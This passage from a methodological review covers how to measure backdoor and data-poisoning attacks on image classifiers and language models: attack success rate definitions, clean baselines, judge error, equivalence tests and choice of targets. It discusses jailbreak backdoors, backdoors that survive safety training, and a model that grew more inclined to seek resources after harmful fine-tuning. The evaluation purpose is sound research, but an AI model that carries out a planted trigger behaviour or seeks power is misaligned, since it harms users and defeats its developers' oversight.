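| All triggered images | 550/1,000 = 55.0% | 113/1,000 = 11.3% | 43.7 points |
| Only images from other classes | 455/900 = 50.6% | 18/900 = 2.0% | 48.6 points |

Including the target class raises the poisoned model's score but lowers the difference between the two models, because the attack cannot change images that already get the target label. In general, if a share π of the test images belongs to the target class and the model classifies a share A of those correctly,

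ASR over all images = (1 − π) × ASR over other classes + π × A

With two equally common classes, π is one half. If A is 95%, a backdoor that works on 10% of the images it is meant to change would score 52.5% over all images.

Papers compute attack success rate (ASR) both with and without test inputs from the target class. *BITE* (2022), a paper on text backdoors, counts only texts from outside the target class, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) applies the same rule to inputs in general. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines ASR as the probability that the model maps an input with the trigger to the target, and doesn't mention excluding target-class inputs. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs. It also reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and finds significant inconsistencies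 in metrics and experimental setups.

Other tasks need different units. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) studies backdoors in object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, and counts manipulated boxes instead of images. A street scene with 20 cars can therefore weigh 20 times as much as a picture of one car. When the attack is meant to make objects disappear, the denominator is the number of boxes the same model draws without the trigger, so objects it would have missed anyway do not count as attempts.

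### Subtracting what an unpoisoned model does

A trigger can change a model's answer even if the model never trained on poison. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed measuring this with a second model trained only on clean data. They test both models on the same triggered inputs and define the attack success rate difference as

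ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

Their results for BERT, a language model widely used for text classification at the time, show how much the baseline can matter:

| Trigger | Texts | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 points |
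| Poetic style | Film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.9 points |
| Poetic style | Hate speech data | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.5 points |

An ASR of 90% in the last row is almost no evidence of the poison's effect. Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high baselines. Rewriting a text as poetry can produce language unlike anything in the training data, which the model then misclassifies. It can also change the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes correct. They classed 21.1% of the rewritten film reviews as unlike the training data, too few to explain a baseline of 79% by themselves. They give examples of changed meaning but don't measure how common it is.

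Subtracting the clean model's rate hides how large an increase was possible. In the third row, the clean model already gives the attacker's label to 79.45% of the texts, so poison could add at most 20.55 points. It added 13.9, about two thirds of that maximum. In the last row, it added only 13% of the maximum. The absolute value in the formula also gives a positive score to poison that makes the attacker's label less common. Reporting both the clean and poisoned models' rates avoids these problems but requires training one extra model.

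A high baseline also prevents researchers from measuring a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, during pretraining. A model at this stage continues text and hasn't yet learned to refuse, so it is expected to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text whether or not the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues point out that the trigger makes a difference only after the model has learned to refuse. To evaluate the backdoor, they would have had to finish every pretraining run and then add instruction and safety training. They chose gibberish and language switching for their pretraining experiments because a model shouldn't produce either unprompted at any stage.

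The fine-tuning experiments on the jailbreak backdoor used only test questions that the original model refused, which lowered the baseline. This filter is sensible, but it uses the model before fine-tuning and questions without the trigger. A model fine-tuned only on the clean data and tested with the trigger would be a more direct baseline.

### Gibberish, German and harmful compliance

The three main measures used by Souly and colleagues are not on a common scale. For the gibberish backdoor, they used perplexity. If a text has T tokens and the model gives the t-th token a probability p_t, given the text before it, then

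perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p_t)

A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as unpredictable, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised average perplexity across their 300 test prompts. They set the threshold for success at a rise of 50 because that corresponds to noticeable damage to the text.

This average can be the same whether the backdoor affected every prompt or only a few. A rise of 60 on all 300 prompts gives an average of 60, but so does a rise of 600 on 30 prompts and no change on the other 270. Both would pass the threshold, although the trigger worked on only 10% of the prompts in the second case. Reporting the share of prompts whose own perplexity rose by more than a stated amount would distinguish the two cases, and readers could compare that percentage more easily with results for other backdoors.

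For language switching, attack success is the percentage of triggered prompts after which the model changes from English to German. Souly and colleagues chose this task partly because its evaluation is objective and depends little on the model's abilities. A harmfulness score may rise with model size because a more capable model writes better answers, and an experimenter could mistake that for greater vulnerability to poisoning.

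Harmful compliance is harder to score. Souly and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each reply as compliance or refusal, using a grading prompt adapted from the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark. For jailbreaks, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) instead counts any reply other than a refusal as a success. Under that rule, a model so damaged that it answers every harmful request with nonsense would have an attack success rate of 100%.

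Averages over training runs can hide failures too. The fine-tuning plots by Souly and colleagues show the individual runs and highlight the median of five for each setting. A median of 95% means at least three runs reached 95%, but the other two could have failed completely. A table of medians would leave out the individual runs.

### How judges err

A model judge makes two kinds of error, and their effect depends on how often the attack really succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

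expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. For one system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%.

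The error is especially misleading at low poison counts. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes and flags 10% of failures. The expected ASR is 11.6%, and nearly all of it consists of false alarms. If the experimenter knows both error rates, she can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Tests against human labels suggest that these errors are often large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 replies labelled by people. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the replies it flagged were real successes, and recognised 97.4% of all successes. Three general chat models acting as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but recognised only 6% to 65% of the successes. Since

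measured ASR = α × TPR / precision

a true rate of 50% would appear as about 58% with the classifier, and somewhere between 3% and 40% with the chat models, if the same figures applied.

The paper recommends reporting an ASR corrected for precision. Multiplying the measured rate by the precision removes the false alarms, but leaves α × TPR, where α is the true success rate. With a judge that recognises only 6% of successes, a true rate of 50% would appear as 3%. Precision also changes with the true success rate, because false alarms make up more of the flagged replies when real successes are rare. Correcting with both TPR and FPR avoids both problems, although those rates can also vary between models.

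*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automatic judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, in a test with 6,642 human labels. The researchers collected replies to jailbreak attempts and had people label only those that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. This selection fills the sample with difficult cases, so the judges would probably do better on an unfiltered set of replies. It also excludes any successful attacks that the first judge missed, so they can't be counted.

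The results do not carry over directly to backdoors, because jailbreak attempts often distort the model's output, whereas Souly and colleagues tested ordinary questions with a short trigger added. One of their poisoned Llama models had a clean accuracy of 100%, so the judge flagged none of its replies to harmful questions without the trigger. That suggests few false alarms on plain refusals, but it is little evidence of how accurately the judge scores replies that comply only partly. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. In a poisoning experiment, that means labelling some replies by hand at several poison counts, both with and without the trigger.

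### One attempt or many

Even with a perfect judge, the ASR depends on how many times the model may answer each prompt. If one answer succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 answers succeeds is 27.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone can raise a score, using 160 supposedly harmful prompts and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Chu and colleagues had earlier measured a success rate of 31% with one answer per prompt and no jailbreak technique. Chouldechova and colleagues measured 83% with 50 answers per prompt, at a setting that makes the output more random. The two teams used different judges, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

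The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier used a similar rule, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts ran the attacker's command. Their highest rate, 92.7% of prompts, would correspond to about 8% of individual attempts if every prompt were equally susceptible. If some prompts were more susceptible than others, the average would be higher than 8%, but we can't tell how much higher from the published rate alone. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, while the success rate of single attempts measures how often the attack works when a user encounters the trigger once.

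In their review of the jailbreak literature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that published code often omits the calculation. Correcting the rate later usually requires detailed records. An experimenter who stores every answer with its prompt and the judge's verdict can calculate the rate under several definitions.

### Near-trigger accuracy

A model that answers every question in German has an ASR of 100% for a German-language backdoor, but it has not learned to respond to the trigger. Clean accuracy would expose this model. It can miss a subtler fault, in which the model responds to any odd phrase that resembles the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy tests for that:

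NTA = (near-trigger inputs on which the model behaves normally) / (all near-trigger inputs tested)

Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy (NTA) using phrases that resembled the trigger. The Llama model with 100% clean accuracy had an NTA of 93% and complied with 96% of triggered requests, so the backdoor was fairly precise. When they trained Pythia on batches made entirely of poison, clean accuracy stayed high but NTA fell somewhat, then returned to nearly 100% during later training on clean data. Pythia had at first learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, which ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

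The result depends on which near-triggers the experimenter picks. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trigger was a name, and the control prompts contained two names from the clean data, two names absent from training, or no name. The unseen names are the harder test because the model had no examples of treating them normally. In their experiment on gaming a grading criterion, the trigger was a whole system prompt, and an approximate version absent from the training data produced part of the misaligned behaviour. A single NTA doesn't measure how quickly the behaviour fades as the input becomes less like the trigger, so it is better to test several degrees of similarity.

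A trigger that still works when misspelled may be more useful to an attacker, even though it lowers NTA. For triggerless attacks, the attacker usually wants success on similar inputs, such as another photograph of the same car. The fall in success rate to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target photograph was therefore a weakness of the attack.

### When to measure

ASR changes during training, so papers should report when it was measured as well as its denominator. Clarke and colleagues usually report the rate at the end of training, but for some experiments they give the highest rate each run reached. The peak is useful for finding out whether a model ever learned the behaviour, but it tends to overstate the true rate because some checkpoints score well by chance. If the true rate stays at 10% throughout a run and the experimenter tests ten checkpoints with 50 prompts each,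 the highest measured rate will average about 17%, assuming independent errors.

The developer, not the attacker, normally chooses which checkpoint to release, so the attack success rate at the end of training is a better main result than the peak rate, unless the developer has a known rule for stopping earlier. An experimenter who reports peak rates should also report the peak for the unpoisoned model, since its measured rate fluctuates too.

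Later training can change the result much more. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia with three different mixtures until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Nobody could have predicted this from a single ASR measurement, whether taken immediately after poisoning or later. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

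A separate run near the end of Pythia's pretraining schedule used five batches of poison, then clean data for the remaining roughly 1,000 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it would drop about as much between clean steps 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest in this part of training, so the ASR might fall faster in other parts.

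Clean fine-tuning almost entirely removed the jailbreak backdoor from Llama. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned data first, followed by harmless instructions, and the attack success rate was near zero after 100,000 clean samples. That is about 3,100 steps at their batch size of 32, although the figure's caption gives 32,000.

Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor with far less data. To simulate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught two poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models to answer German questions in English. They had fine-tuned both models on 10,000 samples, including 90 poison samples for one and 180 for the other. Training on 50 to 100 of the new samples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero. An attack that counts as successful by ASR could therefore count as failed after a short additional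 training run.

Removal is probably harder in practice than in the simulation. The new samples trained the model not to answer in German, which was exactly the behaviour that had been planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose data so precisely. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models, and Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived later training but jailbreak backdoors mostly did not.

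An experiment about released models should measure attack success both before and after the training that follows poisoning. The clean comparison model has to go through the same later stages, because they also change the baseline. For a jailbreak backdoor, safety training lowers the baseline from near 100% to a level low enough to see the trigger's effect.

### The dose-response curve

Once the definition and time are fixed, the experimenter can plot success against the poison count while holding everything else constant. Such a dose-response curve is typically flat at low counts, rises steeply, and levels off. A common formula for this shape is

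S(k) = S_0 + (S_max − S_0) / (1 + (K_50/k)^h)

S_0 is the success rate without poison, S_max is the highest rate the attack can reach, and h controls the steepness. K_50 is the count at which success is halfway between S_0 and S_max. When S_0 = 0 and S_max = 1, this curve matches the one in the size test's regression, with h equal to the coefficient a.

The count needed for a success level τ is then

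K_τ = K_50 × ((τ − S_0)/(S_max − τ))^(1/h)

If the curve runs from 0% to 100% and h = 2, reaching 80% takes twice as many poison samples as reaching 50%, and reaching 95% takes 4.4 times as many. With a steeper curve, h = 4, the factors are 1.4 and 2.1. The choice of success level can also change which attack needs fewer samples. An attack with K_50 = 100 and h = 1 needs fewer samples to reach 50% than one with K_50 = 200 and h = 4, but it needs more to reach 95% (1,900 versus about 420).

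The formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results have a different form but show the same dependence. The next table uses a dataset of 10,000 samples and, for GPT-3.5-turbo, the base of 0.94 discussed earlier.

| Success level | GPT-3.5-turbo, German backdoor | Llama, jailbreak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 19 |
| 80% | 59 | 32 |
| 85% | 64 | 44 |
| 95% | 83 | never reached |

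For GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the success level from 50% to 95% doubles the required number of poisoned samples, whichever base one uses. Under the same formula, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The choice of success level could therefore change the required number far more than a large difference in the amount of clean data.

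The Llama formula levels off at 86%, so the poison count required to reach a target ASR rises quickly as the target approaches 86%, and no count is enough for a higher target. This ceiling is a property of the fitted curve, not of the models. If the data also showed a ceiling, the judge could be one cause. With a judge that detects only 86% of successes and gives no false positives, the measured ASR can't exceed 86% on average, however much poison the experimenter adds.

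## Measuring performance on clean inputs

A backdoor helps an attacker only if the developer releases the model. A developer who finds that the model does badly on ordinary tasks will probably inspect the data or train again, which may remove the backdoor. ASR doesn't measure this damage, because a classifier that labels every picture "frog" scores 100% if "frog" is the target. Backdoor experiments therefore also need to report performance on inputs without the trigger. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower that performance, so the size of the drop measures its success.

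For an image classifier, clean accuracy (CA) is accuracy on the ordinary test set. With language models the term is often narrower. Souly and colleagues use it for the share of prompts without the trigger on which the planted behaviour does not appear. If the planted behaviour is switching to German, a model that never switches without the trigger scores 100%, even if it has lost most of its knowledge. They also ran standard benchmarks to check for that kind of damage.

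### Choosing the baseline

The tests on ARC, PIQA and XSTest used the Llama model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, which had a clean accuracy of 100%. ARC has an easy and a harder set of school science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. XSTest contains harmless questions that look harmful, so refusing to answer one is a mistake.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
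|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On ARC-Easy, poisoning appears to cost 20 points if the baseline is the original model, and to add 25 points if the baseline is the model fine-tuned without poison. The two comparisons fit together:

poisoned − original = (unpoisoned − original) + (poisoned − unpoisoned)

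−20 = −45 + 25

The first term on the right is the effect of fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of poisoning the fine-tuning data, so only the second measures the attack. The original model is still worth including because it shows that this fine-tuning recipe does a lot of damage by itself, which any competent developer would notice.

Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the answer format. Their fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and the fine-tuned models had trouble replying with only the letter of an option. They suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its abilities because its training data was more varied, and they suspect that better harmless data would prevent the loss. They did not test these explanations, but scoring rules can have effects of this size. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting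 answers from one model's stored output, and the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An experimenter can check for a format effect by scoring the same replies twice, once strictly and once by a rule that accepts an answer in any form.

The unpoisoned model may also be an imperfect control. If the researchers matched the number of refusal examples to the number of poison samples in this experiment too, the unpoisoned model saw no refusal examples, and the 25-point difference would combine the effects of 100 poison samples and 100 refusal examples. A second control trained with the refusal examples but no poison would separate the two effects.

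Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a tighter design to study how harmful training data changes a model's behaviour. Every training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. The reference was the model fine-tuned on correct answers alone, which refused 79% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 87% for the original model. The drop could be noise because there were only 35 requests, but other researchers have also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. If Kaplan had used the original model as the reference, this drop would have counted as an effect of the harmful answers.

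In a backdoor experiment, the control model should train on the same dataset, with the original version of each sample in place of the poisoned one. If the attacker wrote the poison from scratch, ordinary samples of similar length can replace it. Deleting the poison instead would shrink the dataset, which hardly matters for 250 documents in a pretraining corpus but removes a tenth of the data in the Llama experiment. Both runs should use the same number of steps, the same seed and the same order for the data they share. Even then, one pair of models can't separate the effect of the poison from ordinary variation between training runs.

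### How much 100 questions can show

Souly and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark. If these are a random sample of the questions one could ask, a score p on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the difference between two models has a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. For refusal rates of 29% and 39%, that is 6.7 points. The difference of 10 points is therefore 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +23 points. The data fit no effect at all, and they also fit a very large one.

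The 25-point gain on ARC-Easy is 3.8 standard errors, and the gains on ARC-Challenge and PIQA are 1.9 and 1.6 standard errors. The three gains average 16 points, or about four standard errors. The poisoned model was almost certainly better than this control at these tests, as scored. But there was only one model of each kind, so the comparison doesn't establish whether poisoning generally has that effect.

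Small differences need far more questions. Suppose both models score about 75% and the experimenter wants two standard errors of the difference to equal one point. Then

2 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/n) = 0.01

which gives n = 15,000 questions for each model.

Paired scoring lowers this number. Both models answer the same questions, and the experimenter compares them question by question. Let b be the share of questions that only the unpoisoned model gets right, and c the share that only the poisoned model gets right. The difference in accuracy is c − b, the models disagree on a share d = b + c, and

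SE_paired = √((d − (c − b)²)/n)

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the error. If the models disagree on 10% of questions and the difference in their accuracy is small, 4,000 instead of 15,000 questions are enough.

The XSTest result shows why papers should report more than totals. If the poisoned model refused the same 29 questions as the control and 10 more, the paired standard error is 3 points and the difference is 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence. If the two sets of refusals overlapped only as much as expected by chance, the difference is 1.5 standard errors. The published rates of 29% and 39% are the same in both cases, so readers need both models' answers to each question to calculate the paired standard error.

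Averaging several answers to each question also helps when the model's output is partly random. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduces the smallest difference that a test would usually detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Extra answers don't replace extra questions, though, because they can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Questions about the same passage also aren't fully independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

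### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can easily miss a real fall in clean accuracy, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the poison did no harm, though researchers often conclude that it does. With 100 separate questions per model, a standard significance test would miss a true fall from 75% to 65% about two times in three. Using fewer questions makes a miss more likely, which favors researchers who want to report a harmless backdoor.

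Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first states a margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. She then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and tries to refute this in both directions. If Δ is the measured difference, she calculates

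z_1 = (Δ + m)/SE and z_2 = (Δ − m)/SE

and concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin only if z_1 is above 1.645 and z_2 is below −1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) distinguishes four possible outcomes of running both kinds of test. The examples below use a margin of 2 points and models that disagree on 10% of questions.

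| Questions | Measured change | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.3 | −0.8 to +0.2 | −0.9 to +0.3 | No detectable loss, and any loss is below the margin |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −1.6 to −0.4 | A real loss, but below the margin |
| 10,000 | −4.0 | −4.5 to −3.5 | −4.6 to −3.4 | A real loss, above the margin |
| 100 | −2.0 | −7.2 to +3.2 | −8.2 to +4.2 | Undecided |

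An ordinary significance test would give the same verdict, "not significant", for the first and last rows.

The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true difference is zero, follows from Lakens's formula. For paired scores it becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d/m² ≈ 8.56 × d/m²

For unpaired scores, 2p(1 − p) takes the place of d.

| | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
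|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, both models at 75% | 32,100 | 8,000 |
| Paired, disagreement on 12% of questions | 10,300 | 2,570 |
| Paired, disagreement on 5% of questions | 4,300 | 1,070 |

The 12% is the median disagreement rate Singh found in 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals. A poisoned model and its control may disagree more or less often, so a pilot run is a better guide. For 12% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, Singh's table lists only 1,855 questions, because his formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing. That leaves only about a 60% chance of passing both. If only losses matter, the experimenter can run just the test against a loss of m, and Singh's lower numbers are then right.

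The experimenter has to choose the margin, because the statistics don't determine it. For a backdoor, a sensible margin is a drop in performance too small for the developer to notice, such as one within the normal spread of clean models trained with different seeds. The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Few researchers do this. Singh examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model practically unchanged, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

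### The Pythia comparison

Souly and colleagues also ran benchmarks on the Pythia model that received five batches of poison near the end of its pretraining schedule, followed by 995 clean steps. They compared it with the original Pythia, a much closer baseline because the two models shared nearly all of their training.

| Benchmark | Clean Pythia | Poisoned Pythia | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
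| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

No score changed by more than one point, and the gains and losses almost cancel. When the researchers re-ran LogiQA on the clean model, the score changed by more than that, from the published 21.5% to 23.0%. These results are much better evidence than the Llama table that poisoning did little harm.

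It still isn't an equivalence test, because the researchers report "no significant difference" without giving a margin or standard errors. The standard LogiQA test set has 651 questions, so an unpaired 90% interval would extend almost 4 points either side of the measured difference. LogiQA is also a poor test here because each question has four options, so a model scoring 22% or 23% is doing no better than guessing, and its score can't show a further loss of ability.

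The 995 clean steps may also have repaired some damage while they weakened the backdoor. The ASR and the benchmark scores should therefore come from the same checkpoint. If the ASR is measured just after poisoning and the benchmark scores at the end of training, they describe two different models.

### Losses that an average hides

When all the poison comes from one class, the loss of accuracy may be concentrated in that class. If accuracy on one of ten equally common classes drops from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy drops by one point, which is within many reasonable margins. With 1,000 classes, it drops by 0.01 points. Reporting the worst change in any class would reveal the loss, although accuracy for each class is measured on fewer test images and so has a larger sampling error.

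Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, yet in 128 of these it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A poisoning paper can report both shares, b and c, without running extra experiments. It should also report them for two unpoisoned models trained with different seeds, since some answers change even without poisoning.

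Accuracy benchmarks may miss changes in behaviour. None of the three Llama models refused any ARC or PIQA questions, so only XSTest showed that both fine-tuned models had started refusing harmless requests. In a preliminary test by Kaplan, harmful medical training data left the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour unchanged, but the model became clearly more inclined to seek resources and influence for itself. Test settings can also hide a change. When three quarters of the medical answers in training were harmful, the share of acceptable replies to new questions about self-interest was 30.4 points below the reference with reasoning switched off, but only 1.2 points below, which is within the noise, when the model reasoned before answering.

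Long answers need a separate test, because a model can still pick the right option from a list after its explanations have become shorter, vaguer or less accurate. Near-trigger accuracy wouldn't show this, because it measures only whether the planted behaviour appears. Experimenters can have a judge grade full replies on a scale, as Kaplan did with scores from 1 to 7, and compare the poisoned model with its control prompt by prompt. The judge shouldn't know which model wrote which reply. The equivalence test also works for these grades, with the margin in points on the scale and the standard error calculated from the differences between paired grades.

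## Choosing targets and the number of training runs

A success rate from one poisoned model applies to only one target and one training run. Another target, or the same target with a different seed, may give a very different rate. The experimenter therefore has to choose which targets to attack and how many models to train before making a general claim about the attack.

### How the target affects the result

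In a triggerless attack, some targets are easier to misclassify than others. An experimenter who tries several targets and reports only the one that worked best will overstate the attack's success rate, even if all the targets are equally hard. Suppose the true success rate is 50% for each of ten targets, and she trains ten models per target. The highest of the ten measured rates will be 74% on average.

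In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) looked at how much attack success varies between targets. Their attack slightly alters training images so that a network trained from scratch mislabels a chosen photograph. They altered pictures of frogs and attacked the first 20 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, one at a time. They describe success as highly variable and conclude that it depends more on the specific picture than on the pair of classes.

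The paper plots the 20 rates without listing them, and it is inconsistent about how many models stand behind each one. The text gives 20 training runs per target and the caption gives 12. If every airplane had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 41 points on average with 20 runs each, and by about 53 points with 12. Only a spread beyond that is evidence of differences between targets. With m runs per target, an experimenter can estimate the real variance between targets as

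σ_T² ≈ s² − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1)

where s² is the variance of the measured rates and p̂ is the measured rate for one target.

The comparison of class pairs has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues tested all 100 combinations of poison class and target class, with five target pictures and two runs per picture, or ten models per combination. Even if every combination had a true success rate of 50%, the best and worst of the 100 would differ by about 75 points by chance. Averages over whole classes are steadier, and they show trucks as the hardest targets and frogs as the easiest. But Huang and colleagues used the first five pictures of each target class every time, so the average for trucks is based on only five pictures.

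Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised earlier papers for testing only particular pairs, and wrote that success rates "change dramatically" when the pairs are random. They re-ran two attacks from 2018 and 2019 on the pairs from the original papers, with 100 trials each:

| Attack | Random pairs | Original pair | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 80% | 12 points | 4.8 points |
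| Convex polytope | 88% | 83% | 5 points | 5.0 points |

These numbers don't justify "dramatically". The difference for feature collision is 2.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 21 points, so it is probably real but could be small. The difference for convex polytope is one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. The original pairs also gave lower rates than random ones, so using them did not make these attacks look stronger. Random pairs are still the better choice, because a result for frogs and airplanes alone doesn't show how much results vary between pairs.

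### Slightly different targets

Schwarzschild and colleagues found a much larger effect when they mirrored the target pictures after making the poison. Mirroring was a substitute for second photographs of the same objects, which CIFAR-10 lacks. Success fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision, as mentioned earlier, and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope. The standard errors of these falls are about 4 and 6 points, so chance can't explain either.

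The test may exaggerate the problem for the attacker, because the networks in these two experiments had trained without mirrored pictures. A network that trains on both versions would probably treat them more alike. The attacks also ran on different networks, with 50 poison samples for feature collision and 5 for convex polytope, so the gap between 7% and 40% isn't a fair basis for ranking them. An attacker can also prepare for variation. Huang and colleagues built poison against more than ten altered versions of the same target and still reached success rates above 10%.

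An experiment should state whether its target is one exact image file or the object shown in it. If the target is the object, the experimenter has to test on pictures that were not used to make the poison.

### Targets for language models

For a backdoor in a language model, the experimenter chooses a trigger, a planted behaviour and a set of test prompts rather than a single target picture. Each of these choices can make the attack easier or harder.

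The choice of trigger can greatly affect the success rate. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, models of the same size had success rates of 92.7% with one trigger and 10.5% with another. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a smaller difference in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that he fine-tuned to detect malicious prompts, with a backdoor that made it label them harmless. With 25 poison samples and three seeds, the average success rate was 100% for a short trigger containing a rare abbreviation, and 79.4% for one twice as long and made mostly of common words.

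Different models can also respond to different parts of the same trigger phrase. Lelle found that the first model responded to the rare abbreviation, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model responded to the ordinary word at the start of the phrase. Near-trigger prompts that reveal the fault in one model may therefore miss it in another.

Differences between behaviours are harder to isolate, because most papers study only one or two, and the model and recipe usually differ between papers as well. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) allows fairer comparisons with a collection of about 800 poisoned models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The collection covers four behaviours and several kinds of trigger, and includes a clean control for every configuration. To test compliance with harmful requests, *ToxScreen* uses 100 prompts from each of six sources, three of which were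 not used in training or model selection. Reporting results for these sources separately shows whether the backdoor works only on prompts like those in the poison.

The trigger's position in the prompt is also part of the test. Hu and colleagues gave their agents the same 1,000 tasks twice, once with the rare trigger inside a block of context and once with the trigger at a random position, and reported the results separately.

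Souly and colleagues used one fixed trigger in each setting, so their figure of 250 documents describes one phrase and one behaviour across many model and dataset sizes. Another trigger might need a different number of documents, even if that number also changed as little with scale.

### Where the variation comes from

A measured success rate varies with the target, the poison made for it, the training run and the sample of test inputs. Suppose an experimenter picks T targets, makes P sets of poison for each, trains m models on each set and tests every model on q fresh inputs. The variance of the overall average is then

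σ_T²/T + σ_P²/(TP) + σ_S²/(TPm) + σ_Q²/(TPmq)

where the four variances belong to targets, poison sets, training seeds and test inputs. Adding targets shrinks every term, while adding test inputs shrinks only the last. For a triggerless attack on one picture there is nothing to sample at the last stage, so that term disappears.

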